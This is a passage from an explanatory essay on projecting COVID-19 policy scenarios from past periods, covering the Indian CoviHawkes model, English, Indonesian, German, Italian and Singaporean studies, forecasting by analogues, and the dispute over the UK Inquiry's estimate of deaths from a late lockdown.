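Later data could not fill the gap. BloombergQuint's *Masked And On The Move! Mobility Back At Pre-Pandemic Levels* reports that India's central bank found in September 2021 that mobility was at its highest since the pandemic began. The team had trained the model on earlier data, which therefore contained no later period of equally high movement. The third-wave projection had to extrapolate beyond the conditions in which anyone had measured Indian cases properly.

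Testing causes a different problem for the strict lockdown. *India's COVID-19 Burdens, 2020* puts the average at only 1,500 samples a day until early April 2020. Siddiqui and colleagues report that laboratories were testing more than 15,000 a day by mid-April and reached 100,000 on 18 May. Because of the lags, movement during the strict lockdown sets R from 9 April to 26 May, almost exactly when testing expanded.

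If infections had stayed level between mid-April and 18 May and cases had risen in proportion to tests, cases would have grown 6.7-fold in 33 days. With a generation interval of five days, that growth would suggest an R of about 1.33, although the true value would be 1. The real distortion was probably smaller, since wider testing reaches people who are less likely to be infected. *Epidemiology and transmission dynamics of COVID-19 in two Indian states* describes this in Tamil Nadu and Andhra Pradesh, where over a third of tests were positive at the end of March and the share then fell as testing grew. Infections were probably rising too, which would also have increased reported cases. The training data therefore link the period of the pandemic when streets were emptiest with rapid growth in cases.

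The same data look very different for December 2020. Ponnaiah and colleagues found that laboratories ran an average of 962,716 tests a day between September 2020 and January 2021, and that cases were in a long, steady decline by the end of the year. A model trained on this record would tend to underestimate how well strict lockdowns worked compared with December's rules. That could be why the two came out almost equal, but only retraining the model on cases adjusted for testing would show whether it is.

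The discount for immunity is probably the most serious weakness, because it includes only reported cases and vaccinated people. In mid-2021, reported cases in India came to about 2% of the population. In the national antibody survey by Murhekar and colleagues, 38% of adults had received at least one vaccine dose, which is about 24% of the whole population. If the discount included everyone with at least one dose, it would have left 74% of Indians susceptible, but the survey found only 32% without antibodies. The previous survey had already shown a similar gap, with antibodies in 24.1% of people at the turn of the year, when reported cases came to 0.8% of the population.

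This error changed during the second wave, which matters because training can compensate for a constant excess of susceptible people by settling on a lower R(t). The rise in antibodies during the wave should by itself have more than halved R. The wave also led to strict lockdowns across much of India, so movement fell as immunity rose. Because most of the immunity was missing from its inputs, the model could fit the decline in cases by attributing too much of it to reduced movement. It would then overstate the effect of a recovery in movement, which is what the no-lockdown scenario was meant to estimate. The network does take in recent case counts, which may have partly substituted for immunity.

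The discount also barely changes during a projected wave, because it takes 14 million more reported cases to lower the susceptible share by one percentage point. The antibody survey estimated 22 to 28 infections per reported case, so a wave of that size would mean 310 to 390 million infections, equal to more than a fifth of the population. Some would be reinfections, but a real wave would run short of susceptible people long before a projected one did.

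### How a small error in R grows

Any of these problems could make the estimate of R too high or too low by 10% or more. When a model uses its own predictions as inputs, even a constant error in R produces a growing error in cases. In the earlier renewal equation example, each day's infections depend on those of the previous three days. Suppose R is really 1.2, but the modeller uses 1.32.

| Day | Infections at R = 1.2 | Infections at R = 1.32 | Excess |
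|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 158 | 10% |
| 2 | 168 | 188 | 12% |
| 3 | 181 | 214 | 18% |
| 4 | 196 | 243 | 24% |

On day 1 all the inputs are observations, so the excess equals the 10% error in R. By day 4 all the inputs are predictions that are already too high, and the same error raises the result further.

If the estimate of R is 10% too high, the ratio of the projection to the correct figure grows by a factor of about 1.1 with each generation of infections. The projection is about 3.1 times the correct figure after 12 generations and 5.6 times after 18. Those generations take two and three months if the generation interval is five days. With Delta's average interval of 3.65 days, they take 44 and 66 days, well within the range of the CoviHawkes projections. If R is instead 10% too low, the projection after 18 generations is only 15% of the correct figure. So if R is known to within 10%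 either way, the highest projection after 18 generations is 37 times the lowest.

Short forecasts hardly reveal an overestimate of R. With a five-day generation interval and roughly level cases, an R that is 10% too high raises the total for a 14-day forecast by only about 16%. A team could reasonably be pleased with that accuracy, but the same model would be several times too high after three months.

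In a real epidemic the growth in the error eventually slows, because a larger wave uses up susceptible people faster. A standard formula gives the share z of initially susceptible people whom a wave infects before it dies out, if immunity lasts and behaviour stays the same:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The wave infects about 31% of susceptible people with a starting R of 1.2, and about 44% with 1.32. The 10% error therefore changes the final size of the wave by a factor of only 1.4, although it can change the number of infections on a given day far more. In CoviHawkes, the depletion of susceptible people limits errors much less, because the model's discount ignores unreported infections, which cause most of the depletion. Its errors can keep compounding after those of a model with realistic immunity would have levelled off.

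### What followed in India

Official figures allow a rough comparison with the projections. Most of the official figures below come from daily editions of the Press Information Bureau's *PIB’s Bulletin on COVID-19* (2021). The figures for 27 December come from a release by the Embassy of India, Cairo, *India achieves the major milestone of ‘1.4 billion’ COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), and those for 23 January come from the Press Information Bureau's *India’s Cumulative COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage exceeds 161.92 Cr* (2022).

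| Date | New cases | Tests positive over the past week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2021 | 44,230 | 2.43% | Press Information Bureau |
| 24 August 2021 | 25,467 | 1.90% | Press Information Bureau |
| 30 August 2021 | 42,909 | 2.41% | Press Information Bureau |
| 4 October 2021 | 20,799 | 1.63% | Press Information Bureau |
| 26 October 2021 | 12,428 | 1.24% | Press Information Bureau |
| 9 December 2021 | 9,419 | 0.74% | Press Information Bureau |
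| 27 December 2021 | under 7,000 | 0.62% | Embassy of India, Cairo |
| 4 January 2022 | 37,379 | 2.05% | Press Information Bureau |
| 23 January 2022 | 333,533 | 16.87% | Press Information Bureau |

Daily counts are erratic. The two August counts, less than a week apart, differ by 68%, whereas a Poisson distribution with an average of 30,000 puts 95% of days within about 1% of that average. A projection interval based only on the model's Poisson term would therefore have been far too narrow even if R had been exactly right. The weekly share of positive tests is steadier. It rose briefly in late August, then fell until the end of December.

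Meanwhile, people were moving about much as they had before the pandemic. BloombergQuint, using Google's data, put workplace visits on 1 October 2021 at 6% below the pre-pandemic baseline, visits to shops and recreation at 12% below, and visits to groceries and pharmacies at 32% above. By 25 October, overall mobility was 8% above the baseline, according to BloombergQuint's *India's economic activity continues to surge*. The Reserve Bank of India's *State of the Economy* (2021) listed "normalising mobility" and the slump in new cases among the reasons for renewed confidence.

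The main condition of the no-lockdown scenario roughly held in October 2021. In CoviHawkes, movement on 1 October affects cases between 17 October and 10 December. Cases declined throughout that period, even through Diwali on 4 November, the kind of festival that the average weeks left out. The projection for current conditions was no more accurate. It showed cases rising at August's level of movement, but cases fell even though movement rose above that level.

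The scenario matched reality only loosely. Movement recovered over several weeks instead of jumping to its old level, people visited groceries far more than before the pandemic, and some restrictions and precautions remained. Immunity is a better explanation than these differences for why the third wave did not begin then. Based on their antibody survey, Murhekar and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect any future surge to be smaller than the second wave, but they warned that cases could rise rapidly if a variant emerged that escaped immunity.

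Omicron was such a variant. New cases rose about 50-fold in 25 days, from under 7,000 on 27 December to 347,254 on 21 January (The Business Standard, *India reports 3,47,254 new Covid cases, 703 deaths in 24 hours*). India had a large third wave a few months after CoviHawkes had projected one, but the projection attributed the wave to a return of normal movement. Movement had returned to normal three months earlier without causing a wave, and the model left out new variants, reinfections and breakthrough infections. When Omicron cases began to climb, more than 90% of Indian adults had received at least one vaccine dose, and a discount that counted them as vaccinated would have treated them all as immune.

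## What can be borrowed from a past period

Rules affect people's movement, which affects their contacts and, in turn, R. CoviHawkes took only movement from the past and used its trained model to convert it into R. Other modellers borrow past contacts or R itself, which saves them from modelling the earlier steps but also brings in more of whatever was peculiar to the old period.

| Borrowed quantity | Example | Main assumption |
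|---|---|---|
| Level of mobility | Workplace visits 60% below baseline | The rules would produce the same movement, and the model's link between movement and spread still holds |
| Contact matrix | Adults meet 3 people a day, children 10 | People would meet as often as before, and in the same age pattern |
| Reproduction number | R = 0.8 | Behaviour, virus, season and immunity would all be as they were |
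| Percentage change | Closing schools cuts R by 30% | The policy would have the same proportional effect from a new starting point |

The past period can also come from somewhere else, as when modellers of England borrowed from Wales and Northern Ireland.

### A borrowed level and a borrowed change

The first three quantities are levels that replace today's value, whereas a percentage change adjusts it. The two approaches give the same result if today's value matches the value before the old lockdown, which it rarely does.

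Suppose R fell from 3.0 to 0.9 in a first lockdown, a cut of 70%. A year later the government considers a second one. A modeller who borrows the level projects an R of 0.9 whatever has happened since. One who borrows the change takes 70% off today's R. Which of them is right depends on why R has moved:

| What has changed since | R today | Borrowed level | Borrowed change | Correct R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
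| Half the population is immune | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| People have halved their contacts by choice | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| A variant spreads 50% more easily | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The first two rows start from the same R, but a lockdown would remove a different share of contacts in each. Immunity doesn't change how many contacts people have, so a lockdown can still remove 70% of them. If people have already cut their contacts to half the normal number, for example by working from home, a lockdown that brings them to 30% of normal removes only two-fifths of what is left.

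In the third row, borrowing the level is dangerous. Starting from 1,000 infections, it projects 349 in the tenth generation, but the correct figure is about 20,100.

A mixed method gets all three rows right. It borrows the level of contacts, which the rules affect most directly, and takes everything else from the present:

Future R = R today × (contacts under the old rules ÷ contacts today)

With voluntary caution, for example, this is 1.5 × (30% ÷ 50%) = 0.9. But the method needs measures of contacts both today and in the proxy period, which few countries had.

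### Contact matrices from two English lockdowns

England's schools closed in January 2021, and the government planned to reopen them on 8 March while other restrictions continued. *Estimating the impact of reopening schools on the reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2* (Munday, Jarvis and colleagues, 2021) combined CoMix survey data on contacts from two lockdowns to estimate what would happen to R. It used the second lockdown, in November 2020, to represent contacts with schools open, and the first two weeks of the third, in January 2021, to represent current contacts.

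Adults had similar numbers of contacts in both periods, but children had many more in November than in January. Depending on the region, the average child met 6.3 to 16.7 other under-18s a day in November and 1.8 to 2.6 in January. Munday and colleagues weighted both contact matrices by how easily each age group catches the virus and passes it on, then divided the dominant eigenvalue of the November matrix by that of the January one. They did this with four sets of estimates for children's susceptibility and infectiousness. In these calculations, reopening schools multiplied R by 1.3 to 1.9, which would raise it from an assumed 0.8 to between 1.0 and 1.5.

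Multiplying R by 1.3 takes it above 1 only if it starts above 0.77. The official estimates used for the starting value ranged from 0.7 to 1.0, so the result depends heavily on which value is chosen.

Using a ratio accounts for Alpha's wide spread since November if Alpha made every contact riskier by the same proportion, because today's R already includes the increase and the ratio stays the same. Changes in who is immune are harder to account for. Vaccination began with the oldest people, which made adults' contacts matter less relative to children's, so reopening schools would raise R by a larger factor than the unadjusted matrices imply. Munday and colleagues therefore also ran vaccination scenarios. In the most extensive, with at least 80% of adults immune, three of the four sets of estimates gave an R of 1.0 or below after reopening, and the fourth gave 1.2.

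Cases kept falling for a few weeks after schools reopened, although a larger share of tests on school-age children came back positive. The projection may have been too high because November's contacts could not reflect the mass home testing that the government introduced around then. But schools closed again for Easter after only three weeks, and R estimated from cases responds slowly to a sudden change among children, whose infections often go unreported. Munday and colleagues could not tell whether testing, less risky contacts in schools or luck while infection levels were low had prevented school outbreaks.

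The survey also has a limitation specific to this use. Parents reported their children's contacts, and parents rarely see what happens in a classroom.

### Values of R for Java

Borrowing R itself requires far less data. *Using syndromic measures of mortality to capture the dynamics of COVID-19* (Djaafara, Whittaker and colleagues, 2021) projected deaths on the Indonesian island of Java from December 2020 under three assumed values of R: 1.25 for the trajectory at the time, 0.75 for immediate suppression and 2.00 for an epidemic without restrictions. The last value came from the first weeks of the epidemic in Jakarta.

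These are values of what the team called the reproduction number under control, Rc, which includes the effects of restrictions and behaviour but not immunity. The model applies immunity separately as people become infected, so R = Rc × S, where S is the susceptible share. A value from March 2020 therefore doesn't include the immunity of that time, which avoids the mistake in the first row of the table above.

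It also makes the projection depend on how many people have already caught the virus. Jakarta used special COVID-19 burial procedures for people who died with suspected infections, including many who had never been diagnosed. These burials suggested a death toll 3.3 times the official one. For Java as a whole, the model estimated that 2.57% of people had been infected by 7 December using confirmed deaths alone, and 6.03% using both confirmed and suspected deaths. At an Rc of 2.00, these estimates give an R of 1.95 and 1.88, so the choice of death count made little difference across the island.

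It mattered more in Jakarta, where infection had spread furthest. On the current trajectory, the model projected a peak early in 2021 with suspected deaths included, and towards the end of the first quarter without them. Deaths in the city peaked in late January, before vaccination had reached the elderly.

The value of 2.00 is the weakest part of the projection. Djaafara and colleagues noted that data from those first weeks were scarce, that people may already have become more careful, and that most other places had higher early estimates. A "return to normal" might therefore have been worse than they projected.

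The link between mobility and R in a past period may not hold later. In Java, movement and R were closely correlated (0.92 when the team estimated R from burials) until Jakarta lifted its first lockdown in June 2020. Afterwards there was little correlation, and R was lower than before at the same level of movement. A version of the model that kept using the early link increasingly overestimated deaths in most provinces. For the later projections, the team let the link vary over time.

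### The effects of single restrictions in Germany

A government deciding which rule to lift first needs to know the effect of each one separately. Aravindakshan, Boehnke and colleagues (2020), in *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave*, tried to estimate these effects from Germany's 16 states, which introduced seven kinds of restriction on different dates in spring 2020. Their linear regression related visits to shops and leisure venues, taken from Google's mobility index, to the restrictions in force that day. It also included temperature, searches for "COVID-19", and fixed adjustments for each state, week and day of the week. A compartmental model then converted the predicted visits into cases.

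Visits fell by 10.3 percentage points with limits on meeting in public and by 5 points with school and university closures. To project the lifting of a rule, the team added its effect back to the predicted visits and kept the other rules in force. Lifting the limits on meeting on 21 April would raise daily cases by 150% over the next 90 days, compared with 46% for reopening schools and universities and 34% for reopening shops. Waiting one more week would reduce these increases to 108%, 34% and about 25%, respectively.

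This approach can produce a projection for any combination of the seven rules, including combinations that no state had tried. But it treats each effect as fixed, whatever other rules apply. Suppose closing shops on its own would cut trips by 30% and a stay-at-home order on its own would cut them by 60%. Adding the two gives 90%. If the order instead removes 60% of the trips that remain after the shops close, the total is 72%. If the order already prevents every shopping trip, closing the shops adds nothing and the total is 60%.

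The order in which governments introduced measures makes it harder to separate their effects. No German state began with limits on meeting, so nobody observed the effect of those limits alone. The estimated effect of stay-at-home orders was almost exactly zero, which may only mean that people were already at home when the orders took effect. Aravindakshan and colleagues calculated that seven measures allow 13,700 possible sequences, including those that omit some measures, but most governments adopted similar measures within a couple of weeks. The researchers explicitly did not claim that their estimates were causal.

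This model measures behaviour only by the change in visits to shops and leisure venues, which doesn't capture the main effect of closing a school, separating children from each other. The ranking of restrictions could therefore be quite wrong even if the regression were perfect.

The model forecast well. For the seventeenth day after its training data ended, it predicted 172,922 cumulative cases, and the reported number was 166,069. But this is little evidence that the separate effects were estimated correctly, because swapping the estimates for schools and for limits on meeting would not change the forecast for a period with both in force.

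### Partial returns to normal movement in Italy

Italy began to lift its lockdown on 4 May 2020. On the same day, a team at Imperial College London published its Report 20, Vollmer, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Using mobility to estimate the transmission intensity of COVID-19 in Italy*. Nobody had yet observed a half-open Italy, so the team interpolated between the two conditions on record, normal life and lockdown. It projected eight weeks from 1 May with mobility at its lockdown level, and with a 20% or 40% return to the earlier level. If visits had fallen by 70%, for instance, a 20% return would leave them 56% below normal and a 40% return 42% below. (A projection for Dublin, described later, also relied on interpolated levels.)

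"20% of the way back" means different things depending on the quantity. In Report 20, R follows an S-shaped curve as movement changes. Take an R of 3.4 in normal life, which was the team's average estimate, and suppose it is 0.6 in lockdown:

| Return to normal | R if mobility is interpolated | R if R itself is interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| 40% | 1.34 | 1.72 |

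Both columns agree exactly with the two observed conditions, but at 20% the epidemic shrinks in one and grows in the other. Data from those two conditions alone cannot show which column is right. Vollmer and colleagues also had data from the days in between, when Italians were reducing their movement, but there were few such days.

Compared with staying at lockdown mobility, a 20% return to pre-lockdown mobility would cause an estimated 3,700 extra deaths over the eight weeks (95% interval 3,000 to 5,000), and a 40% return would cause 18,000 (10,000 to 23,000). In Piedmont, a 40% return would raise the share of people ever infected from 8% to 54%.

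Movement recovered quickly. Most businesses reopened from 18 May and people could travel freely between regions from 3 June, according to *Mobility in Italy after the complete removal of travel restrictions* (2020). Google (2020) put workplace visits at 34% below baseline on 25 May. In June, visits to shops, restaurants and similar places averaged 18% below baseline, according to Statista's *Monthly percentage change in visits to groceries, pharmacies, retail and recreation facilities*. The lockdown had very likely cut such visits by at least 30%, in which case at least 40% of the lost visits had returned.

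Daily deaths kept falling anyway. Italy had recorded 28,238 deaths by 1 May and 34,678 by 25 June, according to the Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, situation report update at 25 June 2020 18.00* (2020). Even though the increase of 6,440 includes many people who caught the virus before 4 May, it is well below the 10,000 extra deaths at the lower end of the 40% scenario's interval.

Deaths fell from an average of 324 a day in the last week of April, based on an earlier Reuters count, to 23 a day in the week to 25 June, according to Italian Ministry of Health figures. Even the 20% scenario's 3,700 extra deaths would average 66 a day over eight weeks, and most should have come late in the period, after infections had had time to grow.

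Vollmer and colleagues called their estimates pessimistic because the estimates left out contact tracing, wider testing, masks and distancing in public places. They also thought that returns of only 20% and 40% were probably conservative. The omitted measures turned out to matter much more than the size of the assumed returns.

I think the trouble lies mainly in the link between movement and R, and less in the interpolation.

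In spring 2020 Italians stopped travelling at about the same time as they started keeping their distance and avoiding crowds. A model in which R depends only on movement counts the effect of all these changes as an effect of movement. When people travelled again but kept their other precautions, the model would project too much spread, as the early link between movement and R did in Java.

The resurgence came in the autumn. On 25 September ANSA (2020) reported 1,912 new cases, the most in a day since the end of the lockdown. The death toll had risen by only 1,123 in the three months since 25 June.

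### Scaling and rebuilding contacts

Scaling is simpler than interpolation because it needs only one observed condition and an assumed multiplier. *A multi-source global-local model for epidemic management* (Márquez Urbina, González Farías and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar method for Mexican states. An analyst proposes how exposed people will be to the virus on each future date, and the method combines this with the remaining susceptible population to project R. The new R changes the projected number of susceptible people, so the calculation repeats until R settles.

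The analyst sets the multiplier by judgement, which is an obvious weakness. Scaling a whole contact matrix also preserves its age pattern, but real restrictions often change that pattern. Between England's second and third lockdowns, children's contacts with each other fell by more than half while adults' contacts hardly changed, so no single multiplier could have turned one matrix into the other.

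Modellers can avoid this by rebuilding the matrix piece by piece. *Mapping social distancing measures to the reproduction number for COVID-19* describes a method that switches contacts on and off by age and setting. With this method, opening primary schools raised R from 0.7 in lockdown to 0.89, and opening secondary schools as well raised it to 1.22. The combined increase is a factor of 1.74, within the range of 1.3 to 1.9 that Munday and colleagues later found from contacts in two actual lockdowns.

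Munday and colleagues also rebuilt contact matrices for the option of opening only primary or only secondary schools. They combined November's contacts for the children who would return with January's for those who would stay at home, which gave an R between 0.9 and 1.2. How everyone else would behave is uncertain. They assumed that adults would go back to their November contacts even if only some schools opened, although fewer parents would then be free to go out to work.

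*The impact of school reopening on the spread of COVID-19 in England* compared eight ways of reopening schools in mid-2020, including half-sized classes. Reopening with half-sized classes was unlikely to push R above 1 by itself, but looser distancing among the wider public had a larger effect than any of the school plans.

### Forecasting by matching past curves

Forecasters reused past epidemics long before COVID-19. In the method of analogues, first proposed for weather by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, they search old records for periods that resemble the last few weeks and base the forecast on what came next. *Prediction of the Spread of Influenza Epidemics by the Method of Analogues* (Viboud, Boëlle and colleagues, 2003) applied it to 938 weeks of French data on influenza-like illness. For regional forecasts one to ten weeks ahead, the correlation with the actual numbers ranged from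 0.81 down to 0.66, compared with 0.73 down to −0.09 for autoregressive models, which extrapolate from a series' own recent values by a fixed formula.

Sentiweb's *Prédiction des incidences par la méthode des analogues* (2018) describes a version of the method of analogues that France's surveillance network has used. It compares the latest five weeks with every earlier five-week stretch, then averages what followed the closest matches. Each match is weighted in inverse proportion to its distance, which measures how much it differs from the latest five weeks. If two matches at distances of 10 and 20 were followed by 300 and 340 cases the next week, their weights are two-thirds and one-third, and the forecast is about 313 cases.

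The method assumes that similar pasts have similar futures. *Predicting influenza with dynamical methods* puts this as "nearby points map to nearby points".

Forecasting from past curves works well for seasonal influenza, which has a long record of fairly regular winters. COVID-19 had no such record, so Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023), in *Learning from the past*, drew on 61 countries and regions instead. They matched the latest 28 days to 27,418 past curves and took the median of what followed the 121 closest. Some of those matches later diverged widely. In May 2022, the curves most similar to those of France, Britain and the United States included some from Romania, Hungary and Italy just before Omicron took off in those three countries.

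The method of analogues selects past periods whose data resemble the present data. A projection from a proxy period instead uses a time when the assumed policy was in force, and the epidemic of that time may look nothing like the present one, as in the Indian no-lockdown scenario. There are also many analogues, so the spread of their outcomes gives some idea of the uncertainty, whereas a strict national lockdown may have happened only once.

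But an average over analogues mixes the different policies that governments later adopted, so it is a forecast and cannot be used to compare policies. Keeping only the matches in which a lockdown followed would bring back the confounding described earlier, even among curves that had looked the same for 28 days.

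## Moving a past lockdown to another date

The same method can estimate what would have happened if a lockdown had started on a different date. Modellers keep the growth rate observed before the lockdown and the rate of decline observed during it, and change only the date of the switch between them. The real lockdown serves as the proxy period for a hypothetical one a week or two earlier or later. Because the two are close in time, the virus, the season and the level of immunity are nearly the same, which avoids several of the problems with using a proxy period from a previous year.

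### What a week is worth

Suppose infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every 14 days during it. Seven days contain 7 ÷ 3 = 2.33 doublings, and 2 to the power of 2.33 is about 5. A lockdown seven days earlier therefore starts the decline from about one fifth of the infections. In general:

Share of infections left at the switch = 2^(−days earlier ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time before lockdown | Share left, 7 days earlier | Share left, 14 days earlier |
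|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20% | 4% |
| 4 days | 30% | 9% |
| 5 days | 38% | 14% |
| 7 days | 50% | 25% |

If the decline is as fast as before, the whole wave shrinks in the same proportion, so a three-day doubling time means 80% fewer infections in total. The lockdown can also be about 33 days shorter, because infections need 2.33 fewer halvings, at 14 days each, to reach any given low level.

*Estimating the Effects of Public Health Measures by SEIR(MH) Model* (Qiu, Xiao and Brusic, 2022) varied the lockdown date in models of Lombardy, Belgium, Switzerland and the German state of Baden-Württemberg. In these models, an earlier lockdown had an exponential effect, while extra hospital beds had at most a linear one.

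### England, one or two weeks earlier

Arnold and colleagues applied this reasoning to England's first wave. They used cases confirmed by hospital and public health laboratories between 3 March and 1 June 2020, because the rules on who could have these tests stayed fairly stable. They multiplied each day's new cases by a growth factor to get the next day's. They chose this method over a compartmental model because critics often distrust such a model's assumptions about, for example, the infectious period.

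In England, voluntary social distancing began on 17 March and the first full day of lockdown was 24 March. The team searched for the two dates on which growth in cases changed, allowing up to 21 days for each measure's effect to appear. The best fits put the first change between 20 and 23 March and the second between 3 and 7 April. Cases grew by about 21% a day before the first change and 6% a day between the two, then fell by 4% a day.

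The team then moved both changes 7 or 14 days earlier. It ran each version 100,000 times, drawing the growth factors at random to reflect their uncertainty.

| Timing of both measures | Confirmed cases by 1 June | Deaths by 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened (modelled) | 158,339 | 46,393 |
| One week earlier | 40,947 | 11,998 |
| Two weeks earlier | 10,494 | 3,075 |

The model fits the real total of 154,027 cases well. In the model, locking down a week earlier cuts cases by 74%, and two weeks earlier by 93%. Simple arithmetic gives the same reductions. Growth of 21% a day multiplies cases by 3.8 in a week and 14.4 in two weeks, so removing one or two weeks of growth leaves 26% or 7% of the cases. The simulations add a range of uncertainty, but the central result depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

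The estimate of deaths is less certain, as Arnold and colleagues acknowledge. They multiplied cases by a fixed ratio of deaths to confirmed cases, so estimated deaths necessarily fell by the same 74% as cases. But care homes arguably had a separate epidemic, driven by poor protective equipment and transfers from hospitals, and an earlier lockdown would have done less to stop it. If only hospital deaths are counted, acting a week earlier would have prevented an estimated 20,740 deaths instead of 34,385.

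The study also found that a lockdown starting a week earlier would have brought new cases down to their actual 1 June level in 35 days instead of 69. England could not have had both the full reduction in deaths and the shorter lockdown, because the estimate of deaths assumes that the lockdown continued until 1 June. A 35-day lockdown would have ended around 21 April, leaving almost six weeks in which cases could have grown again.

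### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The best-known estimate of this kind is in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. It concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. The independent inquiry published the full report on 20 November 2025. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, put the reduction at 48% in a statement.

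The figure comes from a model at Imperial College London, which Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, describe. This is a compartmental model with age groups, care homes and hospitals. The team fitted it separately to each of England's seven health service regions, using deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and blood samples. They then changed the timing of the lockdown:

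| Change | Estimated effect on deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start a week earlier | 25,600 by 1 July, instead of 48,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Start a week later | 132,800 by 1 July, instead of 48,600 | 91,900 to 180,700 |
| End two weeks earlier | 9,400 more by 2 December | 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more |
| End two weeks later | 8,300 fewer by 2 December | 1,100 to 14,100 fewer |

The start date matters far more than the end date, because a week of rapid growth does more damage than a fortnight of slow change. The interval for an earlier start is wide, from about 10,000 to about 33,000 deaths avoided out of 48,600 (21% to 67%).

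The central estimate of 48% is oddly low. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) in a witness statement that the epidemic was doubling about every four days in mid-March. By the simple formula, locking down a week earlier would then have prevented 70% of deaths. Ferguson said the estimate was lower because it covered deaths to the end of November, and the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a smaller spring wave. But Knock and colleagues report their estimate for deaths up to 1 July, before any autumn wave.

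Care homes may explain some of the gap. In the model, they account for 28% of deaths by 1 August, and transmission inside them is still rising during the lockdown. If an earlier lockdown had prevented no care home deaths and 70% of all others, total deaths would have fallen by 50%. This assumption is extreme, because fewer infections outside care homes would have meant fewer outbreaks inside them, but it shows how a fixed ratio of deaths to cases could produce a larger estimate.

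In February 2026 the UK's statistics regulator criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for saying that modelling "has established" the reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* argues that this wording overstated the certainty of a model's output. It also points out, more seriously, that the summary described a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had brought forward the voluntary measures as well. In the model, people in England had already been distancing for a week when the lockdown began on 16 March.

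With Arnold and colleagues' growth rates, moving both the advice and the lockdown a week earlier removes a week of 21% daily growth, which cuts cases by 74%. Moving only the lockdown removes a week of 6% daily growth, which by my arithmetic cuts cases by roughly 40%. The Imperial model would give different numbers, but a lockdown on 16 March without earlier advice would probably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives.

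Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied the same day. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive, and pointed out that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" led to the reduction. Connah also said that the published paper had not made clear what the model had moved, and that this point did not change the Inquiry's position. Connah said the Inquiry had based its conclusion about timing on all the evidence, not on one model.

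Witnesses broadly agreed that the lockdown should have come earlier. One of them, in an article carried by allAfrica, recalls that most said one week earlier, while Matt Hancock, the health minister in 2020, thought three. This supports the judgement that the government acted too late, but it does not provide a second estimate of the number of deaths.

GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) disputed that lockdowns had saved lives at all, citing research that found higher excess mortality once deaths caused by the lockdowns were counted. The model addresses a different question because it covers only COVID-19 deaths. An earlier lockdown also need not be longer, so the harms of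 lockdowns are not necessarily an argument against an earlier date.

In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) criticise epidemic models used in the UK for neglecting most of the variation between individuals. People with many contacts tend to catch a virus early, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly. A model that leaves this out can overestimate how much an epidemic grows when lockdown is delayed. The error should be larger in the projection of 132,800 deaths from a later lockdown than in the projection for an earlier one, because more people would already have been infected.

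### Regenerating behaviour in Singapore

Shifting a growth rate to another date assumes that people would have behaved the same way then. To avoid this assumption, Ye, Dezhkam and colleagues (2026), in *From Urban Mobility to Epidemic Dynamics*, simulated what individuals would have done under each schedule of restrictions. Their data covered the daily movements of 911 people in Singapore from 1 March to 31 August 2020, a period with four phases of restrictions.

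For each person and day, a neural network predicts the share of time spent travelling, how the remaining time is divided among 12 kinds of place, and which modes of transport the person uses. Its inputs include the person's age group, gender, home area and recent behaviour, the day of the week, the current policy phase, and the number of days since that phase began. To simulate a different calendar, the team changes the dates of the phases and runs the network one day at a time, adding each simulated day to the person's history before simulating the next. A compartmental model then calculates infections from the hours spent in each kind of place and mode of transport.

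The team moved the lockdown seven days earlier or later, and separately changed its length from 56 days to 42 or 70. Moving it earlier reduced infections, and moving it later increased them. The 42-day lockdown preserved the most activity and increased infections only modestly.

With the real calendar, the correlation between simulated and actual new infections was 0.59, so a straight line based on the simulation would account for about 35% of the variation in the real numbers. Correlation also ignores scale, so halving the simulated infections on every day would not change it. Some of the errors would affect every calendar equally and cancel out in a comparison. Even so, a fit this loose is weak support for a conclusion that depends on a modest difference, such as the one about the short lockdown.

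The alternative calendars can't be checked against data, because Singapore went through only one. The team tested the network on the last seven days of each phase, after training it on the earlier days. This test measures how well the network predicts another week of the same rules at the same point in the epidemic. But to simulate a 70-day lockdown, the network has to predict days 57 to 70 of a phase that lasted only 56 days.

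Each phase also happened only once, so the network cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of people's fear at the time. The listed inputs do not include the number of infections, so the simulated people behave no differently if an early lockdown keeps infections low. A further stage of training rewards the network for producing behaviour typical of the current phase rather than another. This keeps the simulations coherent when the dates move, but it also builds in the assumption that the same rules would have produced much the same behaviour on other dates.

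### Obedience at lower case numbers

All these studies rely on that assumption. If England had locked down a week earlier, there would have been fewer deaths by then and hospitals would have been emptier, so people might have taken the lockdown less seriously.

The result is sensitive to how well the earlier lockdown would have worked. In the opening example, with a generation interval of 4.95 days, R is about 3.1 before the lockdown and 0.78 during it. Without accounting for immunity, the table compares total infections up to ten weeks after the real lockdown began, if the earlier lockdown had worked less well than the real one.

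| R in the earlier lockdown | Daily change in infections | Total infections, compared with the real lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | −5% | 20% |
| 0.90 | −2% | 35% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 1.05 | +1% | 100% |

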